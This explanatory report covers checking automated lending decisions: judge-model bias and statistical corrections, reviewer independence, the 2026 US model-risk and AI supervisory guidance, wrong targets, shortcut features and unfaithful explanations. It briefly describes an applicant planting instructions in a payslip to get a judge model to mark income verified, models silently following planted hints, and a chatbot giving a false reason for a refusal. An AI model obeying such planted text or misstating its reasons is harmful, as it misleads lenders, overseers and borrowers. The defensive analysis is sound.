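Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to give its own output higher marks than it deserves. Using a different model as the judge can still introduce bias, because Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that resemble them. They had nine judges, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, mark free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

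Kim and colleagues show that shared errors alone can produce this pattern. In their test, a judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own answer. The judge passed wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A lender that keeps an old judge while testing a much better challenger could therefore reject the challenger because the judge marked its correct answers wrong.

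### Correcting a judge's results with human labels

A judge's flag rate is not the error rate, but human reviewers can supply the information needed to correct it. Suppose a judge model flags 6% of the lender's decisions. Reviewers work through a random sample and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, meaning that it passes 97% of correct decisions and has a false-alarm rate of 3%. The correction used earlier for human reviewers then gives:

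true error rate = (6% − 3%) ÷ (70% − 3%) ≈ 4.5%

About 2,240 of the 50,000 decisions are therefore wrong. About 1,430 of the judge's 3,000 flags are false alarms, and the judge missed about 670 wrong decisions. The correction does not identify those 670, so the customers affected are no better off unless someone finds those decisions another way.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If the true specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the error rate would be 3.0%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They also compare the corrected results with ignoring the judge and counting only the errors human reviewers found. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI replies, human labels alone would have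 been more precise than the corrected results of any of the seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better than human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human results and uses the judge to adjust them. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the estimate is:

error rate = human error rate in the sample + w × (judge's flag rate overall − judge's flag rate in the sample)

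The weight w is larger when the judge's flags follow the human verdicts more closely. Suppose reviewers find that 4% of 600 randomly chosen decisions are wrong. The judge flags 5% of the same 600 decisions and 6% of all 50,000, which suggests that the sample has a slightly lower error rate than the full set. The best weight for this judge is about 0.5, so the estimated error rate for the full set is 4% + 0.5 × (6% − 5%) = 4.5%.

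The lender could use the same 600 human reviews in any of these ways, with approximate 95% margins of error as follows:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the errors the reviewers found | ±1.7 points |
| Correct the judge's flag rate for sensitivity and specificity | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.3 points |

Prediction-powered inference makes the 600 reviews about as informative as 900. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

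The two corrections fail in different circumstances. Prediction-powered inference needs a human-reviewed sample that resembles the cases the lender wants to assess. If reviewers labelled decisions in January and a fault doubled the error rate in June, the January labels would distort the June estimate. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works when errors become more common, as long as the judge detects the same share of them. But it becomes very unstable with a poor judge, because the denominator approaches zero. Prediction-powered inference gives a poor judge little weight, so the estimate stays close to the human result.

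Comparing two models is harder because the judge may detect one model's errors more easily than the other's. Suppose the champion and the challenger are each wrong on 5% of decisions, but the judge catches 70% of the champion's errors and only 40% of the challenger's, because it shares more errors with the challenger. If the lender measured the judge's sensitivity on the champion and used it for both, the challenger would wrongly appear more accurate, with a corrected error rate of about 2.8% compared with 5.0% for the champion.

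Fiedler found a real case of this in a test on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but scored 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large judged the answers. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, using the same rates for both models, widened the apparent gap to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the rates differ between models.

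Both methods also rely on the human labels being correct. If the lender's reviewers recognise only 60% of wrong decisions, a correction based on their verdicts will usually underestimate the error rate.

### Judges that gather evidence

An ordinary judge model works only from the information it is given, so it can repeat a mistake in the lender's income total, just as a human reviewer can. Some newer judges can look for evidence before they decide, for example by searching documents, running code or inspecting the system in which another AI agent has worked. Such a judge could add up the electrician's deposits from her bank statements, or check the payment system to see whether an agent had moved a borrower's payment as promised.

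Using a reviewer model that gathers its own evidence should reduce errors that arise because both models relied on the same bad input, but the benefits so far are uneven. You et al. compared five evidence-gathering judges with three ordinary judge models trained to reason about their verdicts. On one benchmark, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary one 73.9%, but the other four evidence-gathering judges scored lower than every ordinary judge. On another, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. The systems used different underlying models, and the benchmarks asked them to assess pairs of finished replies, so the comparison is of little use for predicting performance on tasks in which the decisive evidence is missing from the file.

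Gathering evidence also takes longer, costs more and creates new ways to fail. The judge may check the wrong claim, find a weak source or misread a result, and a wrong verdict can then look well supported. It may also follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. For example, an applicant could add text to a payslip file instructing the judge to mark the income as verified. The lender can limit the damage by giving the judge read-only access and sending cases with unresolved evidence to a person.

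## Who counts as independent, and what the rules require

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can be independent in some respects and not in others. It can be separate from the people who built the model under review, from the people who profit from its decisions, or from the data and assumptions behind it. For example, a judge model bought from another company is separate from the people who built the lender's champion and from those who profit when a loan goes through. But if it receives the electrician's inflated income total, it may still approve her loan for the same mistaken reason as the champion.

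### Independent of whom, and of what

People who build a model find it hard to see mistakes in their own choices. Suppose the analyst who wrote the lender's income calculation counted every deposit as income because few applicants receive one-off payments. If he reviews the electrician's file, he will see a total that follows his rule. A colleague who had no part in that choice is more likely to ask why an insurance payout counts as income. Unlike the colleague, the analyst may also lose standing if the model fails its review.

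A reviewer who did not build the model may still gain from its decisions. The examiners at the British short-term lender earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made. Similarly, a sales manager whose pay depends on loan volume has a reason to accept doubtful approvals, and a claims manager with a cost target has one to accept doubtful refusals. An outside firm has no such bonus, but it wants the lender to hire it again. The lender can reduce this incentive by having the firm report to the board instead of the head of lending.

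A reviewer's independence from the data and assumptions depends on what the reviewer checks, not on who employs them. A lender's employee who adds up the deposits in the electrician's bank statements is more independent of the income calculation than an outside expert who accepts the total.

This kind of independence can matter more than the number of reviewers. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 50,000 decisions are wrong, 400 of them because the lender's system calculated a figure incorrectly. A reviewer who read every file but relied on the system's figures would miss those 400. If she recognised 60% of the other 600, she would find 360 errors. A second reviewer working the same way would raise the total to about 504, and adding more could never raise it above 600. One reviewer who worked from the original documents and recognised 60% of all 1,000 errors would find 600 alone.

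| Reviewer | Separate from the builders? | Separate from those who profit? | Separate from the data and assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another analyst on the modelling team | No | Partly | Rarely |
| Loan officer paid by volume | Yes | No | If he checks original documents |
| Validation team | Yes | Mostly, though it has the same employer | If it rebuilds the inputs |
| Outside firm | Yes | Partly, since the lender pays it | If the lender gives it the records |
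| Judge model from another supplier | Yes | Yes | Not if it reads the same file |

Keeping validators apart from the builders also has a drawback, because the builders know the most about the model. A validator who never speaks to them may take weeks to work out what a data field means, or may report a deliberate choice as a fault. It makes more sense for her to question the builders closely and then reach her own conclusion.

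### Business unit, validators and auditors

Large banks usually divide the work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The business unit, such as the consumer-lending department, owns the model, uses it and watches its monthly results. A validation team tests the model before the bank uses it and again at intervals. Internal audit, which normally reports to a committee of the board, checks whether the other two groups did their work properly.

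Suppose the lender's validators replay a year of loans and find that the champion predicted a 6% default rate for self-employed borrowers, but 8% of them defaulted. The validators record the finding, and the business unit agrees to fix the model by June. In July the auditors check whether the unit fixed it, whether the validators had the data they needed, and whether anyone has started using the model for a product the validators never examined.

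The auditors would not normally repeat the replay. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the current guidance from US bank supervisors. Under it, internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, and doesn't duplicate validation. A clean audit is therefore good evidence that the bank followed its procedures, but if the validators overlooked a fault in the model, the auditors will probably overlook it too.

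A bank can also hire an outside firm to validate or audit a model. The firm may have skills that the bank lacks, and its staff don't depend on the bank's managers for promotion. But the bank sets the scope of the work in the contract, and if it asks only whether the model works as documented, the firm may never consider whether counting every deposit as income was sensible. The bank also has to act on what the firm finds, and supervisors expect it to oversee outside work and make that work part of its own risk management.

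Supervisors provide another check because they don't work for the bank. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported that risk managers had warned that the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence. An internal auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to her own employer. She may know the bank far better than a visiting examiner, but she has less protection if the managers don't want to hear about the fault.

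### What an auditor can learn

An auditor who sees only the model's outputs can still use a list of past decisions to compare approval rates between groups and look for similar applicants who received different answers. If she can also submit invented applications, she can change one fact at a time, such as by leaving out the electrician's $4,000 payout.

However, the auditor has to suspect the payout before she can test it. Forty yes/no facts about an applicant can combine in about a trillion ways, so she will test only the combinations she thinks of or happens to sample. The lender might also recognise the test applications and handle them with more care than usual. The supplier of a rented model may restrict such tests too. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine suppliers' terms of service and found that six restricted them or might do so.

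The auditor can use data and documents to find faults in how the lender built and tested the model. She can recalculate incomes from the original bank statements, and check the training records to see whether the loans used to test the model were also used to train it. She can also find out how many other challengers the lender tried. Suppose chance alone typically shifts a challenger's AUC by about 0.01 in either direction. If the lender tries 40 equally good challengers, and these shifts are unrelated, the best of them will look about 0.02 better than it is, and someone who sees only the winner's results can't detect this.

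Documents describe the model the lender meant to run, and the live system can differ. At Pinterest, the live system lacked some of the information the engineers had used in training. An auditor who can run the live model can check for such differences and measure how many decisions a known fault affects. She might take all 50,000 of the month's applications, find 900 with a large one-off payment, remove those payments and run the applications again. If 140 decisions change, the lender knows within hours how many applicants the fault affected and who they are. A random sample of 500 decisions would have included one or two of those 140.

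An auditor can read the weights of a simple scoring equation and see how much each fact counts. A large language model has billions of parameters that don't form readable rules, so access to them mainly lets her run more tests. Even with full access to a lending model, she can't tell whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A lender that uses a supplier's model may see only its outputs, as some auditors do. US bank supervisors acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a supplier's model, but they apply the same principles to it. They describe sound practice as understanding the model's design and the data used to develop it, and then monitoring its results. The lender has the loan records, so it can compare the supplier's risk estimates with actual defaults without help, but it can't tell whether the supplier trained the model on some of those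 loans.

### The US bank guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance, SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

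The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. The lender's champion is a model, but the step that adds up the electrician's deposits probably isn't. Validators still have reason to examine that step, because the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. A system that made decisions by fixed logic trees, as Michigan's did, might fall outside the definition regardless of how much harm it could do.

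Effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and standing, remains central to the guidance. Suppose a validator shows that the champion counts insurance payouts as income, and the head of lending launches it anyway. The validator had expertise and independence, but her challenge was ineffective because she lacked the standing to change the outcome.

The agencies say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A small bank with three analysts could therefore have them check one another's models without setting up a separate department. The agencies also warn about conflicts of interest, such as opposing incentives for the development and validation groups. Focusing on rigour is sensible in principle, because having a separate team does not ensure a rigorous review, and colleagues can provide one. But an examiner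 can confirm that two teams are separate from an organisation chart, while judging rigour requires reading and understanding the validation work.

The guidance treats outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's estimates with what later happened, as a main part of validation. If the champion predicted that 4.2% of the month's 30,000 borrowers would default, the lender would expect 1,260 defaults. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 70, so the actual 1,500 would show that the model underestimates risk or that conditions have changed since its training. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies suggest using outcomes analysis to evaluate that judgment too. They do not address the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

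The guidance puts less emphasis on comparing a model with other models. The agencies mention comparison as one way to test a model during development, and as an alternative to examining its theory when that would be impractical. A replay against a challenger would fit this description. The guidance does not call on banks to run a live split, have people re-examine a sample of individual decisions, or measure their reviewers' sensitivity, meaning the share of errors they catch.

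The guidance allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a lender could restrict an unvalidated fraud model to 5% of payments. If a bank considers a model immaterial because little depends on its results, it may only need to keep a record of the model and monitor whether it becomes important.

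### How much force the guidance has

The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance had no such threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). Even if the lender in the worked example were a bank, it would be well below the threshold. If its 30,000 monthly loans averaged $6,000, it would lend about $2.2 billion a year. Even with no repayments, five years of loans would total less than $11 billion. The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. A lender that automates every decision could well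 fit that description, but the agencies give no test for this.

The main argument for this lighter approach is that detailed guidance leads banks to do unnecessary work. The agencies say that a practice suited to one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some had thought it did. According to an article in American Banker, the 2011 guidance was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also takes into account the risk of not using models. A lender that waits a year for approval of a better model makes worse decisions in the meantime.

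Critics are more worried about banks doing too little. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the three agencies asking them to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. She argued that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats. Her letter was about examiners' powers in general, but the same worry applies to model risk. A validator losing an argument with the head of lending could once say that an examiner might object, but under the new guidance she has to rely more on her managers' willingness to listen.

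The effect of the change will depend on how banks use their freedom. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the previous guidance, and a large bank with an experienced validation team has little reason to dismantle it. The change may matter more to a bank that is still deciding whether to set up such a team. It is too early for evidence from loan results, since a loan made in April 2026 will not be a year old until April 2027.

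### Generative AI and agents

The agencies left generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and AI agents out of the April guidance because both are new and changing rapidly. They said only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. The guidance therefore covers the lender's credit-scoring model but not the language model that answers its borrowers and changes their payment dates.

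American Banker criticised the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents. The opposing view, in its June article, is that the guidance excludes these tools because they are changing quickly, and that they still need governance. Both views can be right, because a fixed rule written in April might have been out of date by the autumn, but banks were already using the tools and had to choose some controls.

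The agencies said in April that they planned to ask "in the near future" for public comments on model risk and banks' use of AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this as a plan in June, and no such request seems to have appeared by the end of November. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology.

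CNA reported, citing unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to describe how humans oversee the systems and how the bank can shut one down. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the agencies were also asking how banks monitor and approve the actions of AI agents, and whether they can trace an agent's decisions afterwards.

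*Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin of 4 November, gave the agency's examiners a framework for assessing these systems. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots. The bulletin advises examiners that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Riskier uses may also call for more independent validation.

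The OCC's framework distinguishes two forms of human oversight, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. A person may approve each action before it takes effect, or may watch a system that acts by itself and step in when necessary. Either way, the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action, and just clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight.

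A lender can check with arithmetic whether it has enough reviewers. Suppose its agent receives 20,000 requests a month to change a payment date, and one employee who works 150 hours a month has to approve every change. She has 27 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the lender needs about seven people. It could instead let the agent make ordinary changes and require approval only for the 600 requests that involve waiving a fee, which would take one person 30 hours. Someone would still have to review a random sample of the ordinary changes.

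The OCC also recognises that conventional validation may be insufficient for a system that gives varying answers, changes often or depends on a supplier's model. Such a system can take harmful actions without any technical fault. One remedy is to set testable limits on what an agent may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that a bank may treat any action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the lender allows its agent to move a payment by up to 21 days, an automatic check can find every longer change, including those that pleased the borrower, but it can't find a 20-day change that the agent should have refused for some other reason.

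Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises businesses on AI contracts, points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But it gives examiners a reason to ask for evidence that controls continue to work, through testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge. A lender could answer by reporting how many of its planted errors were caught, such as 24 out of 40. An examiner would learn much more from that than from a policy stating that a person reviews the decisions. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, but it did not describe that review. A bank that told an examiner only this much would have given very little evidence that its controls work.

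The OCC encourages banks to consider whether suppliers would give them advance notice of important changes to a model, and whether they have sufficient rights to test it, monitor it and stop using it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests a separate addition to the contract that covers these points, along with audit rights and responsibility for harmful actions. With advance notice, the lender could rerun its 480 questions before a new version reached any borrower. If a large supplier refuses to negotiate, a small lender can choose another supplier, limit what the model can do, or accept the risk.

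The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the proposed replacement for the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. The agencies say many banks had treated the 2023 guidance as a set of fixed requirements and applied strict oversight to every supplier. Comments were due by 16 November 2026, but the agencies extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

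Accepting a supplier's limits doesn't relieve a bank of its duties to customers. If a bank uses a language model to answer a borrower, and the answer includes a $15 fee for moving her April payment when the service is free, the bank remains responsible for the false statement, whoever built the model. The OCC lists invented fees, interest rates and account details among the errors that can harm customers and create legal liability, and encourages banks to correct them promptly.

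## Errors that pass both the comparison and the review

Some errors survive both a well-run live split and a careful independent review, and they go on affecting customers as long as nobody discovers them. The champion and the challenger may both predict the wrong thing, or a model may be right for reasons that won't last. Conditions may change after the tests, or a language model may give reasons that had little influence on its decision.

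### A wrong target that both models share

A model predicts the target its builders chose, which is often a stand-in for what the business wants to know. Suppose the lender wants to make loans that borrowers can afford, but trains its models to predict default within twelve months. Some people repay only by borrowing elsewhere, and the lender records their loans as successes.

Suppose 10% of the champion's 28,500 repaid loans, or 2,850, depend on new borrowing. A challenger that favours applicants with plenty of other credit would cut the month's defaults from 1,500 to 1,350, but 20% of its 28,650 repaid loans, or 5,730, would depend on new borrowing. The challenger wins the comparison, although 7,080 of its borrowers can't afford their loans, compared with 4,350 of the champion's. As with the GPT-4o update, a larger test would not reveal the problem.

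A reviewer of one of these files finds an income that covers the payments, a clean credit report and a decision that follows the lender's policy. The later borrowing isn't in the file. To find the error, the lender could ask a random sample of borrowers how they managed to repay. At these rates, about 200 answers for each model would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a case in American health care. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, they apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm in the study used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next, and did not use race as an input. At the hospital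 that supplied the data, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated their needs.

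The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A challenger trained on cost would have had the same fault, as the researchers found when they trained new models on the hospital's data. The table describes the patients whom two of these models placed in the top 3%:

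| What the model predicts | Share of all costs these patients account for | Share of these patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A comparison that scored models on how accurately they predicted cost would have rejected the model that came closer to measuring need. The Society of Actuaries had used this measure of accuracy to evaluate ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

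The doctors who could override the algorithm corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, a difference that could easily be chance, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been selected. A doctor reading one file could see that a patient was ill, but not that White patients with the same score were healthier. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment.

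The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they built a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially* gives the reduction as 84%. Neither account gives the number of health systems that adopted the new version. The study did not name the algorithm, and eight large insurers declined to comment on the results for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

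When the target is wrong, giving a challenger more information can make it worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the same hospital's data. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. But extra inputs generally improve predictions of the target, so the larger model would probably win a comparison of how well each predicts cost.

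The paper gives a condition under which this must happen:

larger model's error − smaller model's error ≥ −2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

Here Y is the patient's true need, X is the information both models use, and Ŷ is the larger model's prediction. Each error is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the true need. The right-hand side uses the average covariance between prediction and need among patients with the same X. If this covariance is negative, the larger model has the larger error.

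For example, two patients may have the same recorded illnesses, but one spent $20,000 on specialists last year and the other spent $2,000 because he couldn't take time off work. Past spending raises the first patient's predicted cost, although the second patient's illness may be less well controlled.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut feature is information that occurs with the right answer in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. Suppose one broker's application form leaves the middle name blank, and that broker's customers often default. The champion may learn to treat a blank middle name as a sign of risk, which works as long as most applications with a blank middle name come from that broker.

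A challenger trained on the same records as the champion can learn the same shortcut, in which case comparing the two won't reveal it. Reviewers will agree with most of the refusals because most of the broker's customers really are poor risks. The errors begin when a broker with lower-risk customers adopts the same form. The lender could find the shortcut earlier by filling in the missing names and running the applications again.

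*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The paper's own experiments concern a related problem, underspecification, in which a training process can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

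To show this, they trained the same kind of model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines details such as the model's starting values. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier this way and tested them on several sets of photographs:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
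| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Their scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

Medical models behaved similarly. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera.

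Another experiment used hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. Doctors order extra blood tests, sometimes at unusual hours, for patients who need close monitoring, so a model can use the pattern of tests as a shortcut. The researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worse, and scores that had been about the same now differed more widely. When two copies of a model differed only in their random seed, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients in each copy. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on ordinary data, so it didn't need that part of the shortcut.

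A champion and a challenger can have the same default rate on this year's loans but behave very differently in a recession. The live split gives the lender no reason to choose the safer one, and reviewers see only this year's cases, on which both models do well. The lender has to test both on changed data.

A lender can check for one warning sign without waiting for outcomes, by training several copies of its challenger and counting how often they disagree on altered applications. In the image experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and 51% of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Frequent disagreement between the lender's copies would show that the training data did not determine how the model should treat the altered applications. But agreement would not prove that the model is sound, because all the copies may rely on the same ink mark.

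The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones also use information they shouldn't. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hints, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in metadata. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one.

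A model that follows hints will be right whenever the hint is right, whether or not it could have solved the problem on its own. If the lender's 480 test questions accidentally included the expert's answers in a hidden field, a challenger that follows hints could do well in the test but badly with real borrowers. A grader who read its correct answers would see nothing wrong, but deleting the field and repeating the test would expose the problem. Young planted the hints, so the 29% does not measure how often models find such clues in ordinary work.

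### Changed conditions

Suppose a large employer closes several factories, and the champion's default rate rises from 5% to 8%. The challenger was trained on data from the same years of steady employment, and its rate rises from 4.5% to 7.5%. The challenger's rate is still half a point lower in the live split, so the lender promotes it. The comparison is correct, but the new champion will produce 750 more defaults a month than the old one did before the closures.

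A reviewer reading one of the approved applications sees a payslip from the factory, a good credit score and affordable payments. The lender's policy was also written in steadier times, so the approval complies with it. The reviewer may know about the closures from the news, but can object only if the lender lets her use such information. Stress cases would reveal the problem before defaults do. The lender could cut incomes by a fifth in last month's applications, or replay loans from an earlier recession, and see which approvals become bad loans.

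The car-loan experiment in which an algorithm outperformed human underwriters took place in fairly stable conditions. In the working paper *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human underwriting when COVID-19 disrupted the same market. On a 2026 conference poster with the same title, Khoei hypothesized that people act as a safeguard when algorithms fail under unexpected shocks.

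US lenders that sell bonds backed by car loans must publish details of each loan, including whether a person or an automated system underwrote it. Two of them, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, automated more of their lending above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the share of loans underwritten automatically jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 percentage points at 700.

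A borrower with a score of 721 should closely resemble one with 719, but is more likely to have had an automated decision. Comparing borrowers on either side of the cut-off can therefore approximate a randomised trial. Khoei used 179,968 loans to borrowers within 20 points of a cut-off and compared loans made before and after the pandemic began. Before it, automated and manual loans had similar default rates. The table shows how much worse automated loans then became relative to manual ones, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the paper's test statistics:

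| Default within | Relative increase for automated loans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | −1 to 8 points |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1 to 17 points |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2 to 26 points |

The 12-month result could be chance, and the largest estimate can't describe automated loans in general. More than a third of the later loans in this sample were automated. If all of these had become 14.3 points more likely to default, the overall default rate for later loans would have been nearly 5%, but it was below 2.7%. The estimate applies only to borrowers whose underwriting method depended on their side of the cut-off. Crossing the cut-off changed the method for only about 8% of borrowers, so the calculation magnifies any other difference between the two sides more than tenfold.

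Khoei argues that human underwriters tightened their standards while the automated systems kept the same ones. Payment holidays and government support had temporarily raised credit scores, and an underwriter could discount those scores or anticipate layoffs in a particular industry. The loan terms partly fit this account, because automated loans became larger relative to the cars' value. But the estimated increase is 57 percentage points, which is implausibly large for loans that averaged 102% of the cars' value. The data also omit the underwriters' reasons and the applications they refused. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

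A second comparison covered about 4.5 million loans from many lenders. After the pandemic began, 12-month default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 1.2 points relative to lenders that also used human underwriters, and 36-month rates rose by 2.6 points. The effect was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

However, these lenders had very different customers. Before the pandemic, 0.4% of loans at fully automated lenders defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.5% at the mixed lenders. Based on Khoei's averages, the overall rate then fell from about 1.9% to 0.5%. If the default rate had fallen by three-quarters at every lender, it would have dropped about 1.6 percentage points more at the mixed lenders than at the automated ones, simply because it started higher. Khoei adjusted for changes over time among borrowers with similar credit scores and incomes, which should remove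 some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

The results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. In the loan-level comparison, the gap narrowed when Khoei extended the period to three years after the shock. The gap would narrow if lenders retrained their models on new data, but also if the shock faded. Even if people protected these lenders, they did so by deciding live applications and changing loan terms. The study is therefore better evidence for giving underwriters authority over some decisions than for having reviewers reread a sample two weeks later.

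### Explanations that do not match the decision

Suppose a borrower asks the lender's language model to waive a late fee, and it refuses, giving her two missed payments this year as the reason. She did miss two payments, and the policy allows a refusal. But the model waives the fee for other borrowers with the same record, and it refused her because of her angry tone.

If the challenger also refuses, a grader will give both decisions the same mark, so the comparison won't reveal the error. A reviewer who checks the stated reason will find that it's true, and so will a judge model that reads the same file. The lender could find the real cause by rewriting the message politely, without changing the facts, and running it again.

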